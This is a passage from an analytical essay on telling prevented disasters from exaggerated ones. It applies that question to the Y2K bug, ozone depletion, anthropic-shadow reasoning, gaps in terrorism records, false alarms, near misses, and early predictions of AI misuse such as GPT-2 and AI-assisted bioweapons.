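His survey also shows a weakness in Quiggin's comparison. The university's most expensive equipment, such as its medical scanners, would have failed if the manufacturers had not sent corrected software in time. A customer who only installed that software was still relying on the manufacturers' repairs.

### Did other people's repairs protect Italy?

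Supporters of the work reply that organisations in Italy did act. When the country's national coordinator began telephoning the main utilities, they told him that they had already fixed the problem. Umpleby attributes this to multinational companies, which had been working with Italian utilities and major businesses without anyone telling the government. Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, a British body set up to warn companies about the bug, makes a similar point in *Y2K aftermath* (2000). He writes that large Italian and Spanish companies treated the bug as a global business problem whatever their governments did. Estimates of spending support him. In 1999 Italy spent about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela, so by this crude measure it did about half as much as the United States.

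The Conversation argues that the countries and small firms that did little were safe because suppliers distributed corrected software worldwide. Those who started late could also skip a lot of work that others had already done. Koskinen gives the example of lifts, which engineers feared might stop at midnight. About a year of testing showed that they would not, so nobody else needed to check.

Quiggin replies that if copying others late worked so well, Australia should have done it too. That is good advice for one country, but not every country could have followed it, because someone had to test equipment such as lifts first. A large bank couldn't have waited either, because large repairs took years. The US government started its coordinated repairs in 1995 and was still working on them in mid-1999. The natural experiment therefore measures how much a country lost by starting late when others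 had started early, not what would have happened if nobody had started.

Other defenders say that less computerised countries were at less risk. This is convincing for countries whose power stations and telephone exchanges still used analogue controls, which did not depend on the date. It is less convincing for Italy, and Quiggin points out that countries with older computers should have had more of the faulty programs.

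The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices, compared spending in 50 countries after adjusting for the number of computer systems in each. Its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, yet the outcomes were about the same. Because of the adjustment, having fewer computers cannot explain the gap in spending, but the falling price of repairs can explain part of it. Repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and automated tools later cut this to a few cents. At three cents, for example, a country that waited could have done the same work for between 1/67 and 1/33 of the price.

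A third reply rests on a survey. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired, said that over 70% of companies had had year 2000 faults before 1 January 2000, almost none of which the public had heard about. This shows that the fault was real and common. But it is also good evidence for Quiggin's argument, since these companies had found and fixed their faults without inconveniencing anyone. The council itself concluded that most such problems could be fixed that way. The survey doesn't show whether repairs would have gone as smoothly if the faults had all appeared in the same week and every company had needed the same programmers.

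### Partly prevented and partly exaggerated

The evidence supports different answers for different kinds of system. Repairs almost certainly prevented serious trouble in the large, old programs that banks, insurers and governments had written for themselves. Engineers could set a system's clock forward and watch it fail. Los Angeles County estimated from its own checks that about 60% of its systems would have stopped. Smith's Irish Times article *Y2K* quotes Peter de Jager, the consultant who did most to publicise the problem, as saying that organisations paid for repairs because they had run such tests and "the systems stopped working". Even Quiggin, replying to readers of his own article *Y2K* a quarter of a century later, agreed that the repairs had been a success for large organisations whose critical systems relied on correct dates.

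The danger from embedded chips was much smaller than people feared. In late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 tests suggested a rate of 0.001%. With 30 to 50 billion chips in the world, that cut the expected number of failures from around a billion to fewer than half a million. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates and only three or so of those had a fault. Some embedded faults were still serious. When a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000 as a test, they shut the reactor down.

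Most small firms could safely have waited for something to break. But waiting works only if people notice the failure, and the hospital system that miscalculated women's ages gave no sign that anything was wrong.

How much money organisations wasted is still a matter of opinion. Quiggin says most of the money was wasted, and the technology writer Robert X. Cringely told the Irish Times that he guessed about half. Guenier admits that companies may have spent too much but compares the spending to fire insurance, which nobody regrets buying just because the house did not burn down. The comparison is fairer to decisions made in 1997, when little was known, than to those made in 1999, when the estimates for chips had fallen sharply and the early dates had passed quietly. A sensible owner stops paying the old premium once the risk turns out to be much lower.

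### How to tell prevention from exaggeration

One way to test whether a measure prevented a disaster is to look at places that did not take it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprepared country had a 60% chance of visible disruption if the danger was real and a 5% chance if it was exaggerated. One unprepared country without visible disruption would then favour exaggeration by 95 to 40, or about 2.4 to 1, and five would favour it by about 76 to 1. But if corrected software had reached all five, the chance of disruption might be 5% either way, and its absence would not be evidence for either view. The comparison is therefore informative only to the extent that unprepared places did not benefit from repairs made elsewhere.

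Small, early instances of the same failure help in judging a threat because they occur before anyone knows the outcome. For the year 2000 problem, these included the financial-year changes and the faults that companies had already encountered. Such instances are useful only if they resemble the feared event, and even a thousand separate faults in 1999 could not show what would happen if they all occurred at once.

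It also matters which parts of a feared disaster's mechanism, if any, have been demonstrated. Engineers showed beyond doubt that a two-digit year could stop a machine. The forecasts of social collapse also assumed that failures in electricity, telephones and banking would set each other off. Nobody had demonstrated this, and it turned out to be the weak part of the forecasts. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem and defends the repairs, concludes that systems were less tightly connected than people had feared and had spare capacity to absorb failures.

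Finally, forecasters can make their warnings testable by stating in advance the event, the date, how to measure it, and what will happen both if people act and if they don't. Koskinen forecast the end of the world as we knew it only if all work had stopped two years early. That didn't happen, so his forecast can't be tested. The Cooperation Center forecast what would happen given the work actually being done. From September 1999 it predicted few if any serious disruptions and no nuclear safety incidents, and it was right.

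Gartner's forecast came closest to a fair test because it gave different numbers for countries at different levels of preparation. If each affected company had one failure, and a tenth of failures lasted more than three days, then about 5% of companies in Germany and Japan and 7% in Russia and China should have lost a critical system for that long. Failures on that scale would have been hard to hide, and nobody reported them. The forecast therefore failed most clearly in the countries that had prepared least, where prevention is least likely to explain the lack of reported failures. However, many countries did much of their work after Gartner had ranked them, and nobody counted mission-critical failures afterwards, so many short ones could have gone unnoticed.

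### The ozone layer

The same tests give a much clearer answer for the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, which would destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, and later tightened the limits until production almost stopped.

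Comparing countries can't show what the ozone treaty prevented, because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, and a country that ignored the treaty would have had the same ozone layer as the others. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues instead used a computer model to simulate a world in which nobody regulated these gases and production grew by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060 in the simulation, skin-burning ultraviolet light in summer had more than doubled at the latitudes of Europe and the United States. In the real world the average ozone loss is a few per cent.

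The model's weakest assumption is the growth rate. Production that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so production might have grown more slowly even without a treaty. Slower growth would have delayed the damage without changing the chemistry.

Scientists could also check that chemistry in the real atmosphere. In 1987 they flew instruments into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone was low where a reactive form of chlorine was high. The hole was therefore an early case of the feared damage, and it was already the size of a continent. Scientists can also run models of the ozone layer with the amounts of gas that people actually released and compare the results with measured ozone. Nobody could do this for the year 2000 problem, because no model of the world's computers and their connections existed.

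### The preparedness paradox

When prevention succeeds, the danger looks as if it was never real, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. Koskinen described it in January 2000, though not by name, when he found it ironic that people's consistent work on the problem had led others to question whether it had been serious. The harm may come later, when people judge the next warning by the last one. According to The Conversation, climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists often cite the year 2000 problem as evidence that experts should not be trusted.

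Successful precautions can make a threat look exaggerated, but citing this paradox is not evidence that the year 2000 precautions worked, because useless precautions would have been followed by the same quiet outcome.

Quiggin argues that organisations overspent because managers who chose full repair did not risk blame. A manager who chose to wait would get little thanks for saving some money if the decision proved right, and would take the blame if it proved wrong.

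| | The danger was real | The danger was small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager orders full repair | Quiet outcome, and the repair gets the credit | Quiet outcome, and the repair gets the credit |
| Manager waits for failures | Breakdowns, blame and perhaps lawsuits | Quiet outcome, a modest saving and little credit |

In the top row the outcome is the same whether or not the danger was real, so a quiet outcome never shows that those who urge precaution were wrong. Lawsuits made the difference between the rows larger, especially in the United States, where juries had little sympathy for companies that ignored a known risk. Quiggin thinks this helps explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries. Koskinen, from the other side, more or less confirms the account, saying that after a major failure no company could have answered, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

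The same incentives make some of the evidence for the repairs less persuasive. Guenier says he knew of no major organisation that scaled its project down as it learned more, and he takes this as a sign that the risk was real. But managers facing the incentives in Quiggin's table would have kept going whatever they learned.

Incentives do not always favour precaution, though. In the late 1980s Anderson worked for a bank that was about to install software with two-digit years. His boss warned that the new system would have to be ripped out within a few years of completion. The bank's leaders were furious, because the board had already approved the plan, and the boss resigned in February 1987. The bank later spent a fortune on repairs. The pressure was against acting early, when it would have been cheap, and favoured precaution only later. In *A precautionary tale*, Phillimore and Davison (2002)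 find it surprising that the corporations and governments that championed precaution against the bug routinely oppose it for environmental dangers such as global warming. Whether incentives favour precaution seems to depend on who would pay for it and who would be blamed for going without it.

Quiggin proposes that organisations under strong pressure to agree should officially assign someone to argue against the consensus, and that governments should evaluate preventive programmes after they end. Australia's year 2000 effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the official report on it was 17 pages long and did not compare the costs with the benefits.

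### The tests applied to terrorism

The tests work differently for deliberate attackers because a terrorist, unlike a computer fault, can seek out the least prepared country. If terrorists were ready to attack and only good defences stopped them, they should strike where defences are poor. A lack of attacks in badly defended places is therefore stronger evidence of a small danger than Italy's quiet record was. The exception is an attacker who will accept only one particular target.

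The tests also help less for terrorism because there have been so few serious attempts.

| Test | Year 2000 problem | Nuclear terrorism | Bioterrorism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did those who took few precautions fare worse? | Hardly at all, but other people's repairs protected many of them | No. No bomb went off in the 1990s, when much material was badly guarded, or after US–Russian cooperation ended | Unclear. No large attack has tested biodefence anywhere |
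| What did small early instances show? | Faults were common, and companies mended most of them quickly | Thieves took nuclear material, but no group is known to have come close to a bomb | The 2001 letters killed five people, and known groups failed to make an effective weapon |
| Has anyone demonstrated the mechanism? | Yes for single systems, no for a chain of failures across society | Yes for states, no for a terrorist group | Natural epidemics show the possible harm, but no small group has caused one |
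| Did a conditional forecast give a fair test? | Partly. Gartner's forecast failed where preparation was poorest, but nobody counted short failures | Partly. Governments acted after Allison's 2004 forecast, but did little of what he advised after his 2018 one | Hardly. The WMD Commission's forecast applied only if countries failed to act, and it did not define how much action would be enough |
| Most likely reason for the quiet outcome | Repairs to large old systems, and exaggeration of the danger from chips and to small firms | Few serious attempts, with some help from prevention | Little wish to use contagious weapons, and too little skill among those who wanted other kinds |

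## Does the record leave out the cases that matter?

Any estimate based on the absence of catastrophes assumes that the record is complete. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it, many failed plots never reach a newspaper or a database, and people remember some warnings better than others. Philosophers have given most attention to the first of these gaps, but the last two matter more for terrorism.

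### Catastrophes without survivors

An observation selection effect is a distortion that arises because nobody could have observed or recorded some of the outcomes. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom applied the idea to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Scientists estimate how often these happen from the traces of past ones, but nobody could find traces of an event that wiped out all observers. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes missing from the record for this reason. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of events that would destroy the observers.

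Ćirković had already made a related argument in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) about the asteroid that struck the Earth about 65 million years ago. He argued that only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have caused the kind of mass extinction that led to humans. People could therefore never find evidence of a much larger impact at that point in their past, however common such impacts are.

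The 2010 paper uses a simple model. In each period there is a chance *P* of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability *Q*. In the paper's example *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1. The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a critic of the argument, reconstructs the arithmetic behind it. In any period there is a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives, and a 45% chance of one that ends life. Only the first two outcomes leave anyone to look back. Survivors should therefore expect to find eruptions in 5 out of every 55 past periods, or one in 11, although the true chance is one in two. The true chance is 5.5 times the recorded frequency. In general,

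**true chance ÷ expected recorded frequency = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q***

| Chance that observers survive the event (*Q*) | True chance ÷ recorded frequency, if *P* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 |
| 99% | 1.005 |
| 90% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 50.5 |

The factor is large only if the event would probably leave no observers. A terrorist nuclear bomb might kill hundreds of thousands of people, but billions would survive to record it. The anthrax letters killed five people. Even the epidemic in Righetti's central estimate, with 2.5 million deaths, would leave almost everyone alive. *Q* is practically 1 for all of these events, so they cast no anthropic shadow, and nuclear terrorism is absent from the record because it has not happened. The argument could matter only for something like an engineered pandemic that nobody survived.

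If *Q* is zero, the record is empty whatever the value of *P*, so the shadow appears to make the past useless. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) applies this reasoning to cosmic disasters that would destroy the Earth. Life has survived for nearly four billion years, but if intelligent observers take at least that long to evolve, they will always find a past at least that long without such a disaster. On this view, life's long survival could not show that such disasters are rare, or even rule out the hypothesis that they typically strike every thousand years.

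### Thomas's reply

Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He starts from the ordinary rule that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and argues that it doesn't matter whether we could have had different evidence.

To illustrate his argument, suppose Jack lives in the eleventh generation of people on a planet like the one in the model. He knows that *Q* is 0.1, and the geological record shows one eruption, which life survived, before the first generation. He is deciding between a high rate, where *P* is 1 in 2, and a low rate, where *P* is 1 in 11.

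Life's chance of getting through eleven periods without a fatal eruption is 0.14% if the rate is high and 39% if it is low. Its survival therefore favours the low rate by about 281 to 1.

The eruption in the record, however, favours the high rate by about 3.9 to 1. Given that life survived, a planet with the high rate has a 39% chance of showing exactly one eruption, compared with 10% for a planet with the low rate. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed.

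Jack has to count both his survival and the record as evidence. Dividing 281 by 3.9 leaves odds of about 72 to 1 for the low rate, the same odds he would get by ignoring survival and treating the record as eleven coin tosses with one head. The missing catastrophes do bias the record, but the evidence from survival cancels that bias. Thomas thinks the other side neglected the base rate, because they adjusted for the bias and forgot how strongly survival itself counts against a high rate.

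The argument for the shadow gets much of its appeal from a comparison with fishing. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so she can't learn anything about small fish from her catch of large ones. In Thomas's version, Sarah also knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, so the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either version, so that impossibility cannot settle what she should believe. Her conclusion should depend on whether the size of the holes is connected with what lives in the pond. There is a similar connection in Jack's case, because he would be much less likely to exist if eruptions were frequent.

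Thomas's other example replaces the volcano with a dog. Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. Each time his dog sees heads, she has a known chance of barking, but she never barks. A bark corresponds to a fatal eruption. Her silence was more likely if there were few heads, but Jacob has already counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence.

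Someone might object that the dog's barking does not threaten Jacob's existence. Thomas therefore imagines Jill, who lives safely on Mars and studies the Earth's record. She could have discovered a fatal eruption, so she faces no shadow and should trust the recorded frequency. Jack and Jill can share all their evidence about the Earth except that he is Jack and she is Jill. Thomas sees no way for that difference to bear on how often volcanoes erupt, so Jack should believe what Jill believes.

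The same correction lowers the cosmic estimate. To avoid the supposed bias, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation instead of the length of the quiet past, and concluded with 95% confidence that destructive events happen less than once in 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas uses all the evidence and lowers that limit to once in 4.5 billion years, which is in effect the rule of three applied to the 13.7 billion quiet years since the Big Bang.

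### Who still defends the shadow

Thomas acknowledges that his argument rests on a contested principle, that people in ordinary situations should match their confidence to the known chances. Philosophers disagree about this when the number of observers itself depends on chance. Under one of the two main theories, the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random observer in a world picked according to its prior probability. Under the other, the self-indication assumption, you should also consider a world more likely the more observers it contains.

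The anthropic shadow disappears under both theories. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (Taylor, 2023) uses the Cold War as an example. Suppose the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and the two were equally likely beforehand. The chance of surviving was then 1% or 90%, so survival should leave odds of 90 to 1 in favor of the lower risk, and both theories give that answer.

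Toby Crisford found in *Against Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow holds only with two added assumptions. There must be a very large number of inhabited planets, and we must regard ourselves as randomly drawn from all observers who have reached the same point in their planet's history. With enough planets, some will have survived to that point whatever the rate, so finding ourselves there is no evidence of a low rate. In Jack's case, the 281 to 1 would drop out, leaving only the 3.9 to 1 for the high rate.

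Crisford doesn't object to the planets but thinks the second assumption is arbitrary, because it is unclear what "the same point in history" would mean for an alien species. If we count ourselves among all observers at every date, survival becomes evidence again, because planets with low rates of catastrophe have more observers at late dates.

In a discussion that Eli Rose (2024) opened on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer Scott Alexander still thought the shadow might hold for someone who believes in many planets and accepts odd assumptions about observers. He thought having to accept such assumptions was normal when reasoning about these puzzles. Another participant, Trammell, replied that nobody seems to have argued for the particular assumption required. Lukas Finnveden calculated that a small effect remains under the self-sampling assumption if there are two planets. In his example,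 a person who gives the more dangerous rate a 50% probability at the start should end at 38.5% rather than 35.7%. He later agreed with Trammell that this difference comes from a separate puzzle, the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the sequence of human births that the future is probably short. Will Howard objected that people who survive to make a decision will always have misleadingly good records. He then simulated his own example, found that ordinary updating gave the best decisions, and withdrew the objection.

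Crisford also offers a practical argument. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and has to do it again. Someone who thinks survival carries no information will see no reason to keep the same gun. But a player who plans to switch is certain to use the dangerous gun once, and so has about one chance in 1,000 of surviving both rounds. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about one chance in two, so it would be strange to use a theory of evidence that lets people switch.

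For these reasons, the anthropic shadow probably does not justify raising any estimate of catastrophic risk, and in any case it could not have affected the record of nuclear or biological terrorism.

### Plots that nobody recorded

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the same reasoning applies beyond observers and extinction, to any set of things that has passed through an uncertain filter. Police files and newspaper archives are such sets. Jack at least knows how his record was filtered, since it can't contain a fatal eruption, but researchers who study terrorism don't know what share of plots they are missing.

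Ricin suggests how large the gap might be. Righetti reports that about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century are public, while some experts put the true number above ten a year. That would be more than 250 incidents over 25 years, with about 97% missing from the public record. The experts' figure is an impression and may include cases that never came close to an attack, so it could easily be too high.

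None of the public incidents caused mass deaths, and hidden ones almost certainly did not either, since a mass poisoning would be hard to conceal. Including the hidden cases would therefore add only failed attempts. If we treat each incident as an independent attempt, we can calculate the 95% upper limit on the chance of success in the same way as for other records with no successes.

| | Public incidents only | With the hidden incidents |
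| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts in 25 years | 8 | 250 |
| Attempts per year | 0.32 | 10 |
| Upper limit on the chance that an attempt causes mass deaths | 31% | 1.2% |
| Resulting upper limit on mass-casualty attacks per year | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Expected attacks per year if the chance of success rose to 10% | 0.03 | 1 |

If there were more hidden failures, then more people have tried, so intent is more common than it looks, but each attempt is less likely to succeed. These two changes almost exactly offset each other in the fourth row, because we know there were 25 years without a mass-casualty attack regardless of how many attempts there were. The hidden cases therefore barely change the estimate of how dangerous the past was.

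The hidden cases do matter for a future in which attempts become easier. In the last row, the expected number of attacks differs by a factor of about 30, though the 10% is only for illustration. Ricin is a poor weapon for killing large numbers of people. The hidden cases are a warning if the attempts failed because the attackers lacked knowledge, but mildly reassuring if they failed because the poison is unsuitable, since the attackers chose a bad method and might do so again.

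Missing failures also distort published success rates. One version of the Maryland database lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, of which 263 succeeded, or 45%. Righetti suspects that this overstates the true rate, because successes are easier to observe than attempts. If the database held every success but only half of the failures, the true rate would be 29%. He sees the same problem in a study of 23 elaborate, high-value robberies, only five of which failed. He treats that success rate as an upper limit, partly because few people write about robberies that never got started, so the sample probably left them out.

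Gaps in the record matter most when people use it to show that nobody has tried. Suppose ten people this century tried to obtain a contagious agent and failed early. If half of such attempts become public, the chance that all ten stayed hidden is 0.1%, so an empty record would be strong evidence that those attempts never happened. If only 3% become public, as with the ricin figures, the chance is above 70% and an empty record is almost no evidence. An attempt with a contagious agent would probably attract more official attention than a crude poisoning plot, but secrecy might also be tighter.

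Estimates of motive have the same weakness. To estimate how often people might try to start an epidemic, Righetti counts about two comparable cases in 30 years. He accepts that there may be undocumented cases, which would raise the estimate, but he also thinks that engineering a virus is a more specific goal than the recorded plots had, which would lower it. He treats these two corrections as roughly cancelling, but no data support this. If the true number of cases were ten times higher, his estimate of annual risk would rise almost tenfold.

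### Which alarms people remember

People also choose which past warnings to cite, so their examples don't show how often warnings come true. Those who argue that experts exaggerate cite nuclear terrorism, mass-casualty bioterrorism and the year 2000 problem because the feared catastrophes didn't happen, while others cite asbestos because the warnings were right.

The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case studies called *Late lessons from early warnings*. Most are what it calls false negatives, hazards that governments did nothing about despite early warnings. When the editors prepared the first volume, in 2001, they also looked for false positives, cases where government precautions turned out to be unnecessary. They invited industry representatives to suggest some but found none they thought suitable. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers,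 new research shows*, they named the year 2000 bug as a possible case for later study.

Hansen and Tickner's review in the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, covers 88 cases that other writers had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks. They counted a case as a false positive only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 met this test. About a third turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged some sensitive mountain forests. Another third were still undecided. The rest included alarms that no regulator had acted on and bans that replaced one risk with another.

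The four genuine cases were all American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return. In 1977 the government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which scientists wrongly believed caused cancer in people. The Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow food irradiation. The fourth case was the 1976 vaccination campaign.

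In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic, and scientists theorized that large epidemics came every 11 years and that dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years. President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine, which caused some deaths.

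This non-event is unusually easy to interpret, because the campaign left four in five Americans unvaccinated and so cannot explain why no epidemic occurred. The forecasters had relied on patterns from a handful of earlier epidemics, but those patterns did not hold. Their error doesn't show that they were foolish to act. The vaccine programme cost $135 million, while the influenza epidemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented such a loss entirely, it would have been worth buying at any probability of an epidemic above about 3.5%, leaving aside the harm it did. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Some colleagues thought distribution would then take too long, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks began.

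Hansen and Tickner's figures do not support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They counted only alarms on which a government acted. This excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which frightened many parents although large studies have found no such link. The 88 cases also came mainly from a few authors who were collecting examples of overreaction, so they are not a sample of all warnings. Among the cases that evidence has settled, the ratio of about 29 real risks to four false alarms shows how reliable those few authors were, not how often a new warning is correct.

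Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) to measure how often precautions prove unnecessary, but argued that they had used questionable criteria and labelled many uncertain risks as real. The study also required strong proof of safety before counting a warning as false and left a third of the cases undecided, which makes false alarms rare almost by definition.

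The comparison also needs disasters that few people expected. In 1975 the Rasmussen report, an official study of American nuclear power stations, put the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. Hansen and Tickner point out that the estimate left out human error, among other things. For a country with 50 reactors, that range implies one accident every 5 to 500 years on average. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, and the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima followed in 1986 and 2011. Few people collect official reassurances that later proved wrong, or quiet years that nobody had predicted would be violent.

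A fair test of expert warnings would start with a complete list of the warnings made at a particular time, compiled before anyone knew the outcomes. Lugar's 2005 survey comes closer to this than the usual examples, because he asked all his experts the same questions and published their answers in advance. But the survey covered only weapons of mass destruction, and he chose respondents who already worried about them.

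### Near misses

Near misses are some of the most useful entries in a record, but they are easy to misread because the same event can be evidence of both danger and safety.

A near miss shows that the conditions for a disaster do arise and that something stopped it this time, which might have been a reliable barrier or luck. Suppose three accounts of a danger are equally plausible at first. In the first, dangerous incidents are very rare. In the second, they happen occasionally and each has an even chance of ending in catastrophe. In the third, they are common but each has only a small chance of ending in catastrophe. The numbers below are invented.

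| | Incidents are rare | Incidents are occasional and often fatal | Incidents are common and seldom fatal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents expected in 25 years | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Catastrophes expected in 25 years | 0.01 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Probability of no catastrophe | 99% | 37% | 82% |
| Probability of no catastrophe and exactly one near miss | 8% | 14% | 7% |
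| Probability of no catastrophe and exactly four near misses | almost zero | 0.6% | 16% |

Someone who knows only that 25 years passed without a catastrophe should expect about 0.25 catastrophes in the next 25. If they then learn that there was exactly one near miss, the estimate roughly doubles to 0.52, because the near miss makes it less likely that incidents are rare and makes the most dangerous account more likely. If they instead learn of four near misses, the estimate falls to about 0.23. Four escapes in a row would be surprising if each incident had an even chance of becoming a catastrophe, so something was probably preventing catastrophe. Even then, the danger is about 20 times greater than it would be if incidents were rare.

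*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that people learn little from near misses because they judge them as successes. In one experiment, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

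In a second set of experiments, all the participants read the same data on the chance of failure, and one group also read about earlier near misses. That group more often chose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. The near misses made the danger feel smaller even though participants had the statistics.

Research by Matthew Cronin and colleagues, which the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that people's responses to a near miss depend on how they interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks afterwards. When it was described to them as a disaster that almost happened, they took more precautions. Both descriptions can fit the same event equally well, so neither reaction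 measures how dangerous the event was. Judging the danger requires finding out what prevented the disaster and how likely the same thing is to prevent the next one.

It can be hard to tell whether a terrorist plot was a near miss. Al-Qaeda tried to buy three supposed Russian nuclear weapons. If they were genuine, the world had a very near miss. If they were fakes, the plan would have failed without anyone interfering, and the group would only have lost money. There is no public evidence that they were genuine, so the attempt is strong evidence that al-Qaeda wanted nuclear weapons but weak evidence of how close it came to getting them.

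## What has AI misuse done so far, compared with what was predicted?

People who warn about AI misuse sometimes predict that AI will give more people the ability to do harm, and sometimes that someone will do it. Researchers can check a prediction about ability by testing AI systems, even if no criminal uses them. To check a prediction about behaviour, they need a record of what people did, so years without the predicted harm count directly against it. Those years count against a prediction about ability only if many people would have used the ability once they had it.

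In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed harmful uses for GPT-2, a program that generates text, and announced that it would hold back the full version. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might supply the knowledge that would-be biological attackers lacked. Before the 2024 elections, politicians and researchers warned about deepfakes, which are realistic false images, recordings and videos generated by AI. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent, more effective and harder to detect by 2027, as DCNN Magazine reported. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, forecast that AI would transform both attack and defence in computer security within months,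 in an alert quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

| Prediction | Did AI provide the ability? | Did people use it as feared? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Partly. Researchers produced extremist propaganda with it | OpenAI found no strong evidence of this in nine months |
| Amodei on biology, for mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Largely, but nobody has publicly shown that AI can supply every missing step | He did not predict an attack, and reviews in 2026 record none |
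| Warnings about deepfakes in 2024 | Yes | Yes, on a small scale, with no good evidence that they changed a result |
| NCSC on cyberattacks by 2027 | Yes | Attacks are more frequent, but not yet harder to detect |
| Five Eyes on cyberattacks, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, within about three months |

### GPT-2 and fake text

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The company named four harmful uses it could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. It gave no probabilities or dates. It published a much smaller version first, then larger ones in stages, and the full model in November 2019.

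In November 2019, OpenAI reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse" so far. The company had noticed people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but it had found no sign that anyone had built one. GPT-2 did have some of the capabilities needed for misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned copies of it on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist positions, and showed that the copies could generate propaganda for each.

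Those nine months are weak evidence about the danger, because the public did not have the full model until they ended. Misuse would also have been hard to detect. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 had written one online text in a hundred. Out of 10,000 texts, the detector would flag 95 by GPT-2 and 495 by people, so about five out of six alarms would be false. OpenAI acknowledged that the detector was not accurate enough to use on its own.

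In November 2019 OpenAI predicted that people would be more likely to misuse text generators as the output became more reliable and coherent. That prediction has held up better than its original warning about GPT-2. By 2025 the NCSC judged that AI was already enabling more convincing phishing, though with later models than GPT-2. Holding GPT-2 back probably isn't why it caused so little trouble, since OpenAI released it within the year, and other developers had by then published larger models.

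### Biological attacks

Amodei's testimony drew on six months of work by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Certain steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and the team asked whether the AI systems of 2023 could supply it. The systems could do so for some steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from recent progress, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that in two to three years AI could fill in all the missing pieces without suitable guardrails. He warned that this could greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large attack, but he did not predict that any of them would do so.

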